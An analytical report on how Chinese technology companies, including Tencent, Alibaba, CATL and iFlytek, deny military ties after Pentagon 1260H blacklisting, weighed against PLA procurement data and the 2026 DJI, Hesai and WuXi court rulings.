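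In June 2026 Alibaba argued in court that its operations are commercial and unconnected to China's military, as summarized by Dang (2026) in *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, a report in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) quotes narrower claims from the complaint. In those passages, Alibaba says that none of its directors "has any military affiliation" and that its products are built for retail, logistics and business computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence".

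The point about directors is easy to check, but a company can work with the PLA without having a general on its board. The point about products concerns what Alibaba designed them for, and armies also need logistics and computing. Hesai had made much the same argument about its sensors and lost in court.

### Ranking the denials

The statements below are ranked by how many kinds of military tie each would rule out if true, regardless of how likely it is to be true. Putting Tencent's filing above its press statement is a judgement call, because only the press statement rules out ordinary sales to the PLA. The Alibaba entry is based on the quoted passages of the company's complaint. The broader summary of its argument would rank close to CATL's.

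| Rank | Denial | What it would exclude if true | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CATL, January 2025: "never engaged in any military-related business or activities" | Any military work or sales, past or present | Civilian links to the state that the law also counts |
| 2 | Tencent's exchange filing, January 2025 | PLA ownership, control or agency, and being a military-civil fusion contributor; PLA affiliation too, if Tencent meant the amended law | Ordinary sales to the PLA, on a narrow reading of the law |
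| 3 | Tencent's press statement, January 2025 | Being an arms maker or a current supplier to the military | Past sales, joint research and indirect affiliation |
| 4 | Alibaba's court complaint, June 2026 | Directors with military affiliations, and products built for defence | Sales of ordinary products to the PLA |
| 5= | Zhipu's statement, January 2025 | Nothing specific; it rejects the Commerce Department's decision as a whole | Any particular military customer or project |
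| 5= | SenseTime's statement, January 2025 | Nothing specific; it rejects the Pentagon's decision as a whole | Any particular military customer or project |
| – | Megvii on the 1260H List | No public reply found | Not applicable |

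## What the denials leave open, and what outside evidence shows

A company could truthfully make even the broadest of these denials and still be correctly listed by the Pentagon. CATL said in January 2025 that it had never done any military-related business. When the Pentagon published its reasons for listing the company in June 2026, it cited CATL's affiliations with MIIT and SASAC and did not mention the PLA.

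Tencent's statement that it is "not a military company or supplier" leaves more open than CATL's. The 1260H definition lists affiliation with the PLA as a tie, but not sales to it. The Pentagon might still treat a sale as evidence of affiliation, and has not said how close a relationship must be to count.

### Five cases

Suppose first that a subsidiary sells software to the PLA and the parent has signed nothing. The parent's claim that it is "not a supplier" would be literally true but would mislead readers about the group. The parent could still meet the 1260H definition, because indirect affiliation has been enough since the 2024 amendment, and a company can be indirectly affiliated through a subsidiary. The Pentagon may have something like this in mind for Tencent, but it has not said so.

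A company that sells through a reseller can more credibly deny being a military supplier. It sells to a contractor, which builds the software into a system for, say, a barracks, and it may never learn who the final customer is. Most people would accept "not a supplier" from a company that didn't know, but not from one that sent its own engineers to install the system. The sale alone would probably not meet the definition, though the company could still meet it through some other tie.

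In December 2025, a group of Republican committee and subcommittee chairs urged the Pentagon to list more companies, including Livox, a lidar maker that grew out of the drone company DJI (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). One of their reasons was that Livox supplies a self-driving truck programme at FAW Jiefang, which has also built a tactical vehicle for the PLA. That vehicle appeared in a parade in 2015, five years before the truck deal, and the chairs did not claim that it carried Livox sensors.

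When the PLA buys a dual-use product off the shelf, whether the company's denial is true depends on who sold the product. If the PLA orders ordinary translation software from the company's sales team, the company is a supplier and its denial is false, even if the software was made for civilians. The denial would still be true if an officer bought the same software in a shop.

The district court in the Hesai case made the definition easier to meet by not requiring that the PLA buy or use the product. An appeals court reversed that judgment in August 2026 because of the procedure the Pentagon had followed. The appeals court did not decide whether the district court's test was right (Garcia, 2026, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*).

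The Pentagon does not seem to need evidence of army use to list a company. Moolenaar and colleagues point out that in a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, the PLA showed off a rifle-carrying robot dog made by Unitree, a Hangzhou robotics company. Yet the Pentagon's published reasons for listing Unitree are its links to SASAC and its "Little Giant" label.

Joint research with a military institute doesn't contradict Tencent's phrase, since nobody sells anything. It also fits the legal definition best. Affiliation with the PLA now satisfies either part of that definition, and Congress wrote in the original text that affiliation with MIIT can include research partnerships and projects. It is unclear how much research is enough. Moolenaar and colleagues proposed listing the phone maker Xiaomi partly because a researcher linked to it had co-authored a 2021 medical study with teams from PLA hospitals.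 The Pentagon did not add Xiaomi in June 2026, so perhaps one paper is not enough.

The phrase is also true of a company whose AI model the PLA downloads for free. A download alone should not meet the definition either because, apart from the catch-all, the law covers ties that a company has or things it does. But it is hard to tell whether a case involves only a download or something more.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models openly, is an example. The Republicans wanted it on the Pentagon's list, citing a State Department official who had told Reuters that it appeared in more than 150 procurement records for the PLA and others in the defence industry. A record might mention DeepSeek only because a contractor had offered to install its free model. But the official also said DeepSeek provided technology services to PLA research institutes, which would make it a supplier.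 The letter does not reproduce the records, and the Pentagon left DeepSeek off its June 2026 list.

### What the PLA's contract notices show

The most direct outside check on a company's denial that it supplies the PLA is what the PLA says it has bought. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They believe this is the largest such dataset in any public analysis.

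The researchers found candidate notices by searching for Chinese keywords, then classified each one twice, once by the words in its title and once with an OpenAI language model. A person decided when the two disagreed. They also used the model to extract the winners, bidders and prices, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" excludes medical systems but includes data collection, virtual reality and hardware that may support AI, so a contract in the dataset may not be for a weapon, or even for what most people would call AI.

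Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more and classed 243 of them as "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but their contracts were small. Those with a published price totalled $100.8 million, against $242.9 million for the state-owned companies. The biggest state-owned supplier was the electronics group CETC, with 90 contracts.

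The researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its website. This cut the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. A subsidiary whose website didn't name its parent could therefore count as an independent company.

### iFlytek Digital

iFlytek Digital, a Hefei company with close ties to iFlytek, won 20 contracts in the two years, more than any other vendor. One was for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System", another was for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", and others involved data processing and analysis. McFaul and colleagues do not say which PLA units were the buyers or how much iFlytek Digital earned. At the average price for nontraditional vendors, about $170,000, the 20 contracts would be worth about $3.4 million.

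Whether these count as iFlytek's contracts is debatable. iFlytek Digital was its subsidiary until 2021, when iFlytek gave up its shares, according to reports cited in the study. iFlytek executives ultimately benefited from the new ownership. McFaul and colleagues treat the two as separate companies with continuing links. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi’s parade*, an article about the study, names only "iFlytek" and doesn't distinguish between them.

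This is like the subsidiary case, but with an extra layer of separation. iFlytek could probably deny winning these contracts and be technically correct. But if its executives still own the company that did win them, that answer would leave out the most important fact. iFlytek neither admitted nor denied the contracts in its 2019 replies, because those replies came years earlier and were about the Xinjiang listing, with no mention of the armed forces.

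The contracts are still much better evidence of a military tie than anything the US government has published about iFlytek, which is on the Entity List over Xinjiang, not military work.

### Tencent, SenseTime, Megvii and Zhipu

McFaul and colleagues do not discuss the other four companies. They also do not name all 1,560 winners, so any of the four could have won a few contracts without being mentioned. None could have won as many as iFlytek Digital, the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

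Zhipu's closest connection to the data is Tsinghua University, where the research behind the company began. Tsinghua won seven of the contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones and another for a prototype that models the behaviour of several AI agents working together. The study does not link Zhipu to any of the seven.

The Republicans' letter adds little about these companies either. Moolenaar and colleagues welcomed Tencent's listing but added no evidence about it. Under large AI models, they proposed only DeepSeek, and they did not name Zhipu. Zhipu's place on the Entity List can't fully explain the omission, because they proposed CloudMinds, a robotics company that the Commerce Department had put on the same list in 2020. They may have thought the evidence against Zhipu was weaker, or that it did too little business in the United States to qualify,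 so its absence from the letter doesn't show that it has no military ties.

CSET's discussion, the letter and the published reasons for the US listings do not identify a PLA contract or a joint project with a military institute for any of these four companies.

A company's absence from public notices proves little, though, because the dataset leaves out classified purchases, covers a small fraction of the PLA's procurement documents, and lacks a set of notices from the first four months of 2023. A company that does well in public tenders may later win invitation-only contracts that never appear in public notices.

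The notices also name the winning bidder, which may not be the company that made the software. Megvii has mostly reached government clients through integrators, and a PLA sale made that way would probably appear under the integrator's name. Joint research might leave no notice, and a free download would certainly leave none. Of the five cases, the notices are likely to show only a sale by a subsidiary and a direct sale of an ordinary product.

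### DJI and Hesai in the appeals court

The gaps in the public record also make it hard for an innocent company to clear itself, so it matters whether the Pentagon has to explain its accusations. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on that question twice in four days in August 2026. DJI and Hesai each won on some points but stayed on the list.

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, was challenging its January 2025 listing. The Pentagon had sent it a report whose two main findings were that DJI contributed to China's defence industrial base and that it knowingly received assistance through the military planning apparatus. In DJI's copy, officials had blacked out everything under the first finding's heading. The district court still upheld the first finding, using other parts of the report and the arguments of the government's lawyers.

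The appeals court rejected that approach on 14 August. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote that judges must assess an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave, and that here there was "no publicly stated rationale". The court sent the question back to the district court, which may now read the classified explanation. A DJI spokesperson called the ruling "a significant step toward correcting an unjustified designation", according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. That goes further than the appeals court, which did not find that DJI contributes nothing.

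DJI lost on the second finding. The Pentagon's unclassified case relied on China's recognition of DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, which makes companies eligible for subsidies and tax breaks. DJI was one of 1,636 such centres, and it said that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status. Its lawyers told the court that it had never received help through the scheme. Garcia dismissed this as a "self-serving assertion" that could not outweigh the Pentagon's evidence. The evidence that DJI was receiving the benefits was a news article, so a flat denial evidently carries little weight in court even when the case against a company is fairly thin.

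Hesai won on 18 August on procedural grounds. A 1260H listing harms a company's reputation and disqualifies it from some government contracts. Garcia held that the Constitution therefore required the Pentagon to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the decision final. The Pentagon argued that advance warning would give companies time to hide their ties, but it gave no specific reason to expect this of Hesai. DJI had failed with a similar complaint because it argued only that the listing had shut it out of its trade, which was hard to believe of the market leader.

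The court did not rule on the evidence against Hesai. It left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process, as it had in earlier national security cases. *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), an interview with the winning lawyers, confirms that neither company had come off the list. In the interview, Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, says the Pentagon's reading of the law would cover almost any technology company operating in China, even American ones. He was speaking for a client, but his complaint has some force, given a status that more than 1,600 centres share.

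### What the rulings mean for Tencent and SenseTime

Tencent has more to gain from the Hesai ruling than from the DJI ruling. The Pentagon has not called Tencent a military-civil fusion contributor, so it does not have to give Tencent the explanation that was missing in DJI's case. The Pentagon's only published ground is that Tencent is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". Since the 2024 amendment, the law has required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company, and a court might ask whether such a short statement is enough.

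Tencent could also argue that it should have seen the unclassified evidence before the June 2026 listing. That argument would fail if the Pentagon had already shown it the material in private. If the argument succeeded, Tencent would probably stay on the list, as Hesai has, while the Pentagon started again. But Tencent would then see at least the unclassified part of the case against it and would have to answer with its own evidence. The Pentagon's material and Tencent's answer would both be more informative than anything the two sides have said so far.

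The case of WuXi AppTec, a drug research and manufacturing company, shows why the Pentagon's wording is not proof either. The Pentagon gave three grounds for listing the company in June 2026: indirect ownership by SASAC, indirect affiliation with SASTIND, and indirect affiliation with the PLA. The third is also the ground it gave for listing Tencent. On 7 August a judge found all three grounds factually deficient and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continues, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and the evidence on Tencent may be stronger.

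Alibaba's lawsuit could matter more to SenseTime, because the Pentagon gives the same grounds for listing both companies: indirect affiliation with SASAC and affiliation with MIIT. Dang reports that Alibaba argues the Pentagon has no evidence. In July 2026 a judge gave Alibaba a reprieve from the rule that had made all its lobbyists drop it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). Baptista and Chen's *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026) reports that on 26 October it also won a preliminary injunction against some of the contract restrictions tied to the list. Neither order took Alibaba off the list. If a court finds those two grounds too weak to support Alibaba's listing, SenseTime would have a good reason to ask for the same result.
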